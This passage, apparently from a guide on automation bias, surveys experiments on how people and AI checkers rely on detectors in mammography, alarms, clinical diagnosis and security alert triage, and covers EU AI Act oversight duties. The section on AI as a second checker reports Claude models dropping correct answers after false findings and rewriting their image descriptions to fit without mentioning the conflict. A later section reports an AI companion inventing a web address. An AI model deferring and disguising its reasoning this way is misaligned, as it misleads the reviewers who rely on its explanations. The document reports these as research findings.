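Kunar tested the idea in 2022 on students who had just learned to recognise a few cancers. In each of two experiments, about 20 students judged 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements. A hundred of the images contained a cancer. As in the experiments in the previous section, Kunar put a red box on the cancer in 60 of these images, put it in the wrong place in 20, and left it out of the other 20.

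| | Arrangement | Cancers missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Boxes from the start | 26% | 30% |
| First experiment | Answer first, then see the box on request | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment | Boxes from the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second experiment | Answer first, then always see the box | 21% | No significant difference |

Showing boxes on request worked badly for finding cancers because students asked for them on only 34% of images. They asked about as often on images without cancer as on images with it, so they apparently couldn't tell when they needed help.

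The 32% and 21% figures come from separate experiments, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for showing the marks every time than it seems. Many students in the first experiment had answered within a fifth of a second, so Kunar urged those in the second to take their time. Comparing 29% with 21% is fairer, because the same students produced both figures.

Most of that improvement came from images with a misplaced box. Students who had already judged the whole image were less likely to overlook a cancer outside the box. But when the box was in the right place, answering first raised misses from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer. They spent only about half a second on the second look, too little to search the image again.

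The best order therefore depends on how often the detector marks the right place. Kunar's overall miss rates seem to be unweighted averages over the three kinds of image, although correctly boxed cancers were three times as common as either other kind. If so, students missed about 26% of the cancers that were not correctly boxed when they answered first, and about 40% when the boxes came at once. Weighting by the number of images gives overall miss rates of 17% and 20%, a much smaller gain from answering first. If a detector correctly marked more than about three quarters of the cancers, people would miss fewer when the marks came at once, provided that they treated the better detector in the same way.

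The email team can't fully copy this arrangement, because an analyst who opens only flagged emails knows the detector flagged them. But the team could hide the score and the suspicious link until the analyst has recorded a first impression, or sort the queue by score without showing verdicts, as Bono did with one group. In Kunar's second experiment, the second answer took about 40% as long as the first. If the same were true for the email team, a second look at all 1,040 alerts would cost about $2,200 a week and would have to prevent at least five of the 20 wrongful lockouts to pay for itself.

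### Alarms with several levels

An alarm that looks the same whether the detector's score is very high or just above the threshold encourages people to ignore true alerts along with false ones. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as red for probable faults and yellow for possible ones. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these alarms on people who did a tracking task while watching a row of numbers for a signal. They concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

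*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones. Participants did one task while an alarm warned them about problems in another. The ordinary alarm's alerts were true 43% of the time, and people acted on about 70% of them. The likelihood alarm split the same alerts into red ones, which were true 88% of the time, and yellow ones, true 29% of the time. People acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones. They ignored more alerts in total, but most of the ones they ignored were false.

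A further experiment, reported by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added an amber level. In it, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30 of 100 containers were faulty. The detector raised 68 alerts, 29 of them true. Students could not inspect the containers before deciding which to repair, and they lost the same number of points for an unneeded repair as for a missed fault.

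The published response counts let readers estimate how many wrong decisions each alarm led to. The students had no other evidence, so they could not have told true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Unneeded repairs | Faults missed despite an alert | Total errors | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 | 35 | 29 |
| Red and yellow | All 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 11 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
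| Red, amber and yellow | All 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 | 18 | 17 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with each added alarm level. The reduction was statistically significant for unneeded repairs but not for misses. Much of the benefit came from the extra information, since even a perfect user of the single-level alarm would have made 29 errors. The students with three colours also came closest to the best result their alarm allowed.

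Setting a stricter threshold on an ordinary alarm might help as much as adding a third colour. Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students with three colours treated yellow almost like silence, so the alarm worked like an ordinary one with a stricter threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this directly. The three-colour alarm and the stricter ordinary alarm both helped people tell real faults from harmless cases better than an ordinary alarm with a low threshold did. People missed the fewest faults with the stricter ordinary alarm, even though that detector itself missed more. A team should therefore correct a badly set threshold before it adds levels.

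For the email team, the thresholds worked out earlier give three natural bands:

| Band | Emails a week | Malicious | Chance of being malicious | Value of reviewing the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 129 | 29.7 | 1 in 4 | $25,100 |
| Middle | 308 | 9.9 | 1 in 31 | $4,400 |
| Lowest | 603 | 5.4 | 1 in 112 | −$4,150 |

The best threshold already leaves out the lowest band. Labelling the middle band is riskier, because an analyst who treats it as the students treated yellow warnings will lose $4,400 a week. Ignoring a weak warning made sense in the chemical plant, where the only alternative was an expensive repair, but not when a $5 review can settle the matter. An analyst can't tell from the colour alone which of these situations applies.

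### Telling analysts how often alerts are true, and letting them check

After a practice session, Wiczorek and colleagues told their students how often each kind of alert was true. The students still acted on nearly a quarter of the yellow warnings in the two-colour version, although ignoring them all would have lost them fewer points. Knowing the precision didn't stop people from matching their responses to it. Because every student received the figures, the experiment can't show how much the figures helped.

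An analyst who learns that 4.3% of alerts are true may similarly conclude that about one in 23 is worth opening. The team should tell analysts both that about one in 23 of the flagged emails is malicious and that every flagged email is worth opening. Neither experiment tested such an instruction.

The evidence is better for giving people a quick way to check alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants could not check an alarm and at most half of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number of them. They ignored far fewer when they could look at the underlying data.

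This fits the earlier calculation for the email team, in which alerts that were usually false were still worth following up because checking them took little effort. Manzey and colleagues found that the benefit persisted even when each check took more effort.

Checking alerts takes time away from other work. In Wiczorek and Manzey's study, the option to check improved decisions about alerts with both kinds of alarm. It also made people worse at their other task when they used the ordinary alarm, but not when they used the likelihood alarm, perhaps because people could use its levels to tell which alerts needed a check. Overall performance was best when people had both the likelihood alarm and the option to check.

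### Withholding doubtful output

A team might prefer to hide the detector's verdict when it is likely to be wrong, and let the analyst decide alone. This is meant to prevent the errors analysts make when they follow wrong verdicts. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that an analyst who sees no verdict will perform as well as one who has no detector.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. Each judged nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Clinicians decided separately whether to treat each condition.

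They judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored how likely each cause was. In one randomly chosen group, clinicians saw every score. In the other, the model hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that "the model defers to you". These are the results for the diagnoses on which the model was wrong, along with a few correct predictions that the researchers also hid for realism:

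| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Unneeded treatments returned to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so a team that withholds predictions as a safety measure could still leave patients worse off than with no AI.

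The comparison with "no AI" is weaker than the comparison between the two randomised groups, because clinicians always judged the cases without AI first, and tiredness or haste could have affected their later judgments. Between the groups, withholding prevented unneeded treatments but had almost no effect on missed ones.

The message "The model defers to you" is meant to have clinicians judge without the model's influence, but some may read it as a sign that the model found nothing. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by making everyone confirm that the model might defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. The scores that remain on display can also influence clinicians. One who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure may settle on pneumonia because it comes to mind more easily. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people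 saw either all of the model's output or none, and withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

A real detector will usually withhold its opinion when a score is close to the threshold, so the withholding is also informative. At the email team's best threshold, an email with such a score has a 1.65% chance of being malicious, about 15 times the average for unflagged emails. An analyst who takes "no opinion" to mean "probably harmless" therefore makes a serious mistake. A message that included the 1.65% figure might prevent this mistake, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

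With AI, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed needed treatments only 2 percentage points more often than they did without it. Among clinicians who were new to such tools, the increase was 13 points. Training might therefore help, but the experienced users were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the two groups.

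Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, an advantage no working system has. As a result, about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A system that must estimate which of its predictions are wrong will hide many correct ones too, and analysts will lose whatever help those would have given.

### Workload and fatigue

An arrangement that works with rested analysts may fail at the end of a long shift. In Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment, the benefit of being able to check alarms depended on how much other work participants had. Busy analysts skip optional checks first, so a team should include time for checking when it decides how many alerts each person can handle.

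*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of fatigue in 36 military personnel trained to find dangerous objects on sonar images of the sea floor. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three sessions, a detector circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Participants accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in every object they reported.

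With the detector's help, participants found targets about as accurately at the end as at the beginning. But their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the detector less, although its accuracy had not changed.

This isn't evidence that the detector protected participants from fatigue, because they all did the session without it at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day, while still alert. Nobody knows how well they would have searched unaided after a night without sleep. Each session also had only five targets of the most important type, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

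Accurate confidence ratings matter because commanders use them to decide what to send to investigate an object. Similarly, many security teams let analysts close an alert alone if they feel sure and escalate it if they don't. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that this rule becomes less reliable as a shift goes on, while accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. A team could send a fixed share of late-shift decisions to a colleague, however confident the analyst feels. That would require extra reviews, and the study did not test it.

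### When a second checker helps

A second person who checks every confirmed alert can stop false ones before they do harm. In the original email example, the analyst confirms about 60 alerts a week, 40.5 true and 19.9 false. Suppose a colleague with the same skill reviews those 60 for $5 each, and the team locks an account only if both confirm the alert.

If the colleague's mistakes are independent of the analyst's, the colleague wrongly confirms only 2% of the 19.9 false alerts. Wrongful lockouts almost disappear, and the weekly gain rises from $25,350 to about $30,750, even though the colleague dismisses four of the malicious emails.

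A second check helps only to the extent that the two checkers are wrong about different emails, and their mistakes are rarely independent because some harmless emails look suspicious to everyone. The check can still pay when they share some mistakes, but not if the colleague repeats more than about 56% of the analyst's false confirmations. If the colleague repeats them all, the gain falls to about $21,000, because the second check prevents no wrongful lockouts and loses four true finds.

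A second review of the roughly 980 dismissed alerts would not be worthwhile at these prices. Even an independent colleague would find only four more malicious emails and would lock out about 20 more people.

Checkers can also make the same mistakes because one has seen the other's answer or both rely on the same evidence. In the Robert Williams case, the contractor's choice was based on the same video as the software's match. The email team would get a more independent check by phoning the supposed sender than by asking a colleague to look at the same screen.

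Analysts can sometimes do better by working together, however. Kunar describes earlier experiments in which pairs missed fewer rare cancers than individuals did. Pairs who searched together became better at telling cancers from clear images, while pairs who searched separately missed fewer because they were more willing to report something. Discussing a case can add information, as long as each person has already formed a view.

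### AI as the second checker

An AI model can be an inexpensive second checker, but it may defer to the first opinion it is given. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images in a small pilot. Each model answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a written statement attributed to a radiologist.

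| | Questions answered correctly at first | Dropped the right answer after false tool output | Dropped it after a false statement attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of 13 correct answers when the false finding seemed to come from a radiologist, and only one when it came from the tool. The pilot doesn't establish that the word "radiologist" caused the difference, because the radiologist's statement appeared as ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool's output appeared as data, and only if the model called the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool for 7 of its 15 questions, so it never saw the tool's false finding on those questions.

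Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. This suggests that it resisted the tool by mostly ignoring it, rather than by judging its findings well. A checker that ignores the tool is independent of it but gets little help from it.

When a model switched to the wrong answer, its explanation hardly ever mentioned the conflict and often described the image differently to fit that answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first reported a normally curved diaphragm and then, after the false statement, reported that the curve was gone. Someone who read only the second explanation would have taken it for independent confirmation of that statement.

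An instruction to verify the tool's findings against the image reduced the errors of three models, for example from 15 to 9 of 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reductions were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Roy and colleagues had planned to continue to 251 questions but stopped at 20, so the exact rates are unreliable. The risk is still serious enough to justify a simple precaution. A team can ask the AI for its answer before giving it anyone else's conclusion, and use that first answer even if the model later changes it.

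### A checklist in order

A team can take these steps in order, since the earlier ones affect how much the later ones matter. It can try out the untested steps on its own analysts with seeded cases, which the next section covers.

| | Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the threshold until even the weakest alert is worth a review. | Yes for a stricter threshold, in a simulated control task. The exact setting comes from calculation. |
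| 2 | Put the evidence needed to check an alert within easy reach, and allow time for the check. | Yes, in laboratory experiments. |
| 3 | If the detector often marks the wrong place or nothing at all, have analysts record a judgement before they see its marks. | Yes, in one experiment with students. The limit of about three quarters comes from calculation. |
| 4 | Split alerts into two or three levels of likelihood. | Yes for fewer unneeded actions. No clear effect on misses. |
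| 5 | State how often each level is true and what the analyst should do about it. | Not tested separately. |
| 6 | Withhold doubtful output only if missed cases matter less than false alerts, and say how likely a withheld case is to be real. | Mixed for withholding. Not tested for the wording. |
| 7 | Send some late-shift decisions to a colleague regardless of the analyst's confidence. | One study found that confidence became less accurate. The remedy is untested. |
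| 8 | Have a second checker answer before seeing the first answer, preferably from different evidence. | A small pilot supports the concern for AI checkers. The remedy is untested. |

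## Testing the detector and its analysts together

Several steps in that checklist are untested, and the evidence for the rest comes from other detectors and analysts. A team can only find out whether its own setup works by testing its detector and analysts together.

The email detector can bring the team a large weekly gain or a large loss, depending on how well the analyst judges its alerts, so the detector's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it helps. The formula for the best aided d′ gives only an upper limit, and participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments fell well short of it.

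### Setting up the test

The test compares three conditions on the same cases: analysts without the detector, the detector alone, and analysts with the detector. The detector helps analysts only if they do better with it than without it. If analysts with the detector do worse than the detector alone, the team should change the detector's role or how it presents its output.

Analysts may remember a case they have already judged, so each analyst should see each case only once. The team can split the cases into two sets. Half of the analysts judge the first set with the detector and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. The order of the two conditions should also vary between analysts, so that tiredness doesn't affect one condition more than the other.

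The test cases must include both kinds of detector error, real cases it missed and harmless cases it flagged. A good detector makes few errors, so the team may have to plant some, as Microsoft's phishing trial did. The most realistic errors to plant are ones the detector has made before.

The test also needs more of these errors than a team might expect. Suppose analysts working without the detector miss 17% of the attacks it would fail to flag. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 27% when analysts use the detector, the team needs about 270 judgements of such attacks with the detector and 270 without it. It needs more if each analyst judges several attacks, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

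Such numbers are hard to reach at a realistic base rate. Only one email in 2,000 is an attack that the email detector misses, so 270 judgements of such attacks would require about 540,000 judgements in all. Real attacks can be even rarer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks.

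A practical compromise is to test in two stages. First, the team compares the three conditions in a session with many real cases. Then it hides a few test cases in normal work to see whether analysts make more errors when real cases are rare. The team must reweight the first-stage results to match the real mix of flagged and unflagged attacks. If analysts miss 10% of flagged attacks and 40% of unflagged ones, and the session contains equal numbers of both, they miss 25% of all attacks in the session. In the real email stream, where 45 of the 50 attacks are flagged, they would miss 13% at the same error rates. The true figure is probably higher, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

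The test cases should also be more recent than the ones the developers used to build the detector. For software that filters alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting the data by date and reporting how performance declines over time.

### What to report

A single accuracy figure hides the errors that matter most, so the team should report these results for each condition:

| Result | What it measures | What a poor result may mean |
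|---|---|---|
| Misses on flagged cases | Share of flagged real cases that analysts dismiss | They give alerts too little weight |
| Misses on unflagged cases | Share of unflagged real cases that analysts miss | They rely too much on the detector's silence |
| False confirmations | Share of harmless cases that analysts confirm, flagged and unflagged separately | They accept false alerts, or can't check them |
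| Time | Minutes per case, including second checks | The detector adds more work than it saves |
| Harm per error | Cost of each kind of miss and false confirmation | A low error rate may still be expensive |

The totals across flagged and unflagged cases also matter, because a rise in misses on unflagged cases doesn't by itself prove automation bias. To judge whether using the detector and analysts together is worthwhile, the team should multiply each error rate by the number of cases it applies to in a normal week and by the harm of each error, then add the results to the cost of the analysts' time.

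Ndichu and colleagues define two further measures that suit a busy team: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift.

### Verification bias

All these results depend on knowing which cases are real. In everyday work, a team usually investigates only the flagged cases, which makes the detector look better than it is.

Suppose the email team correctly determines whether each flagged email is malicious but never opens the others. It finds 45 malicious emails, all of them flagged, and calculates a detection rate of 100%. The true rate is 90%, because the detector missed 5 of the 50 malicious emails. If the detector got worse and flagged only 25 of the 50, the team would still calculate 100%. This is verification bias, which arises when the detector's result determines whether anyone checks a case. It doesn't affect alert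 precision, which depends only on flagged cases.

Checking a few unflagged emails helps only if the team scales up its finds to account for the unflagged emails it didn't open. A team that opens 100 unflagged emails a week will find about one that is malicious in 18 weeks, while the detector flags 810 malicious emails. Adding these up gives a detection rate of 810 ÷ 811, or 99.9%. But the team opened only one in 90 of the unflagged emails, so its one find represents about 90 missed malicious emails, and the corrected rate is 810 ÷ 900, or 90%. This correction is very uncertain because it is based on one find, and the data would fit any detection rate from about 62% to more than 99%.

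Another solution is to wait for missed cases to be discovered later, as the MASAI researchers did with interval cancers. This works less well in security, where victims may never learn that their passwords were stolen.

The person who decides the correct answer for each test case should not know the detector's output. Otherwise, if that person wrongly accepts an alert, they will record a false alarm as a correct detection.

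### Random audits

A random audit is the most direct way to look for misses, but it takes a lot of work when misses are rare. If the email team opens a random share s of its 8,960 unflagged emails, the chance that it finds none of the five malicious ones is about (1 − s)⁵, which falls to 5% when s is 45%. The team must therefore open about 4,000 emails for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would cost about $20,000, most of the week's gain.

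Spreading the audit thinly over many weeks is easier to staff, but the team would need more emails, about 5,400, for the same chance.

The team can open fewer emails if it concentrates on those that scored just below the threshold. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the 2,080 highest-scoring unflagged emails contain four of the five misses, and opening about 1,100 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a new kind of attack may receive a very low score, so the team should still open some emails from the whole range of scores.

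If an audit of n independent trials finds no misses, the miss rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. This follows because a true miss rate of p gives a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no misses, and setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n.

If the team opens 1,000 unflagged emails and finds no attack, up to 0.3% of unflagged emails could still be malicious. At that rate, the detector would miss 27 attacks a week instead of five, and its detection rate would be only 63%.

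### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed in an analyst's normal work. Evans and colleagues used this method in their hospital study of rare cancers. Seeding needs far fewer cases than a random audit because every seeded case is informative. By the rule of three, if analysts recognise all of 30 seeded attacks, their miss rate on such attacks is probably below 10%. If they recognise all of 300, it is probably below 1%.

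| | Random audit | Seeded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How many real cases get through? | How often do analysts catch cases like these? |
| Number needed | Often thousands | Dozens to hundreds |
| Can it reveal a new kind of attack? | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | Someone must establish the truth about every case | The seeds may be easier or harder than real cases |

A team needs both seeded cases and audits. Seeded cases show what analysts do with an attack the detector didn't flag, which would take years to learn from audits because attacks are rare. Audits are still needed to estimate how many attacks the detector misses, because the team chose how many seeded attacks to insert.

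Seeding can also change how carefully analysts search. Five seeded attacks a week would double the number of attacks among the unflagged emails, and analysts who find attacks more often may search more carefully. One a week would disturb the work less, but after a year the team would have only 52 results, and a measured miss rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Analysts should know that the team uses seeded cases but not which ones they are, and someone must make sure that a seeded attack doesn't lock a real account.

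### AIDA: missed attacks and workload together

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report a good recent test of a detector alone in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Their system, AIDA, uses a large language model to investigate security alerts and either close them or send them to an analyst. One part searches the logs and proposes a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. A third decides, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it on.

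The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and tested AIDA on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They reported both the share of attack alerts that AIDA wrongly closed and the "investigation load", the share of all alerts sent to analysts. The table adds three reference points to their results.

| | Attack alerts closed | Alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |
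| Majority vote of three simpler investigations | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| Close everything | 100% | 0% |
| Send everything | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect judgement | 0% | 18.0% |

The majority vote sends analysts less than half as many alerts as AIDA, so a buyer who saw only the workload would prefer it, but it closes more than half of the attack alerts. The attack produced 18% of all alerts (last row), so AIDA, which sends analysts 18.4%, could send almost no fewer without closing real ones.

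The 3.1% represents seven attack alerts that AIDA closed. They included all three alerts for service scanning, in which an attacker looks for programs to target, and one of the two for privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains greater control of a computer. AIDA missed only three of the other 220, which came from two kinds of website scanning. Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five alerts are too few to support a conclusion about the rare kinds, but the example shows why a team should record the harm from each error. Missing one of 126 alerts about the same kind of scan may not matter if an analyst sees the others, but missing a privilege escalation could matter a great deal.

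Attacks were also much more common than in many security centres. AIDA sent on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (1.2%), and 95% of the alerts it sent on came from attacks. If its error rates stayed the same where only 0.01% of all alerts came from attacks, fewer than 1% of the alerts it sent on would come from attacks. In a second scenario, where 6% of 337 alerts came from attacks, AIDA missed one attack alert in 20 and sent on two harmless ones.

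The test also began with alerts from other detectors, so an attack that set off no alert could not count as a miss. No analysts took part, so the results cover only one of the three conditions. Tsegai and colleagues did not study how people would use AIDA's record of each investigation, which they leave for future work.

### An AI companion in daily use

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied the opposite situation, with real analysts but no independent source of correct answers. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre and built an AI companion there that collects evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. In the last months of the project, six experienced analysts chose when to use it, and the researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 cases.

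Analysts kept some or all of the draft text in 91% of cases. They agreed with the verdict in 67% and kept the recommendation in 69%. Measuring only text reuse would have greatly overstated agreement, because analysts often kept the evidence but deleted the recommendation.

The analysts had good reasons for some of their changes. The companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which university students often use for ordinary purposes. The analysts knew this, but the companion could not look it up.

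Less reassuringly, the published counts imply that analysts made 34 of the companion's verdicts less serious and only two more serious. They accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. The companion may have been right every time, or it may have missed attacks that the analysts also missed. Even if an independent reviewer found no attacks among those 38 cases, by the 3/n rule the miss rate could still be as high as about 8%.

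Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. For example, one analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the AI companion had invented it. Analysts therefore did some checking, but nobody reinvestigated the cases independently, so we can't tell from the study how many errors analysts accepted. The researchers themselves say that the analysts were not independent judges of the companion's accuracy.

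The study also lacks a measured baseline. The three main users reported large time savings, which the researchers estimate at 30% to 50%, but the times for manual work are the analysts' own estimates. By the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Manual times are much easier to measure before analysts start using a detector.

### Why agreement proves so little

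Suppose a detector gives 100 verdicts and 95 are right. An analyst who accepts them all agrees with it 100% of the time and makes five errors. A second analyst corrects only the five wrong verdicts, agreeing 95% of the time and making no errors. A third accepts the five wrong verdicts and overturns five right ones, which also gives 95% agreement but ten errors.

Careful analysts should agree often with an accurate detector, but careless analysts would too, so high agreement isn't evidence of good judgement. Frequent disagreement isn't either, because analysts may be overturning correct verdicts. To judge the analysts, the team needs to know how often they agree with the detector when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong.

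### Warning signs in use

A change in agreement can still be a useful warning. The change may have a harmless explanation, so the first response should usually be a test. The responses below follow from the errors described earlier, but none of the studies tested them as a set.

| Warning sign | Possible explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts accept nearly every verdict and spend less time on each | The detector improved, or analysts stopped checking | Plant wrong verdicts of both kinds. If analysts accept them, have analysts record a judgement before they see the verdict. |
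| Analysts confirm a shrinking share of alerts | Attacks became rarer, or analysts began to dismiss true alerts | Seed flagged attacks. If analysts dismiss them, make checks quicker or raise the threshold. |
| The number of alerts changes suddenly | The incoming cases changed, or the detector did | Measure precision again on a random sample of alerts, then reset the threshold. |
| Analysts change verdicts in only one direction | They know something the detector doesn't, or one answer is more convenient | Ask an independent reviewer to judge a sample of changed and unchanged verdicts. |
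| An attack comes to light among cleared cases | An expected miss, or a new kind of attack | Audit similar cases, and stop clearing that kind automatically until the audit is finished. |
| Accuracy falls during the shift | Fatigue, or harder cases at that hour | Compare results on similar seeded cases early and late, and reduce the load if the fall is real. |

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act will soon require providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to give some attention to automation bias. They must supply each system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output, understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

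A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The exemption could therefore cover a case like the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

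These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There are now two main dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
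| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether analysts over-rely on a system. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address two possible causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

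Planting errors in the system's output would show whether analysts notice when it is wrong. A checklist could confirm that a manual warns them about automation bias, but such a warning may do little. In the trial mentioned earlier, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.
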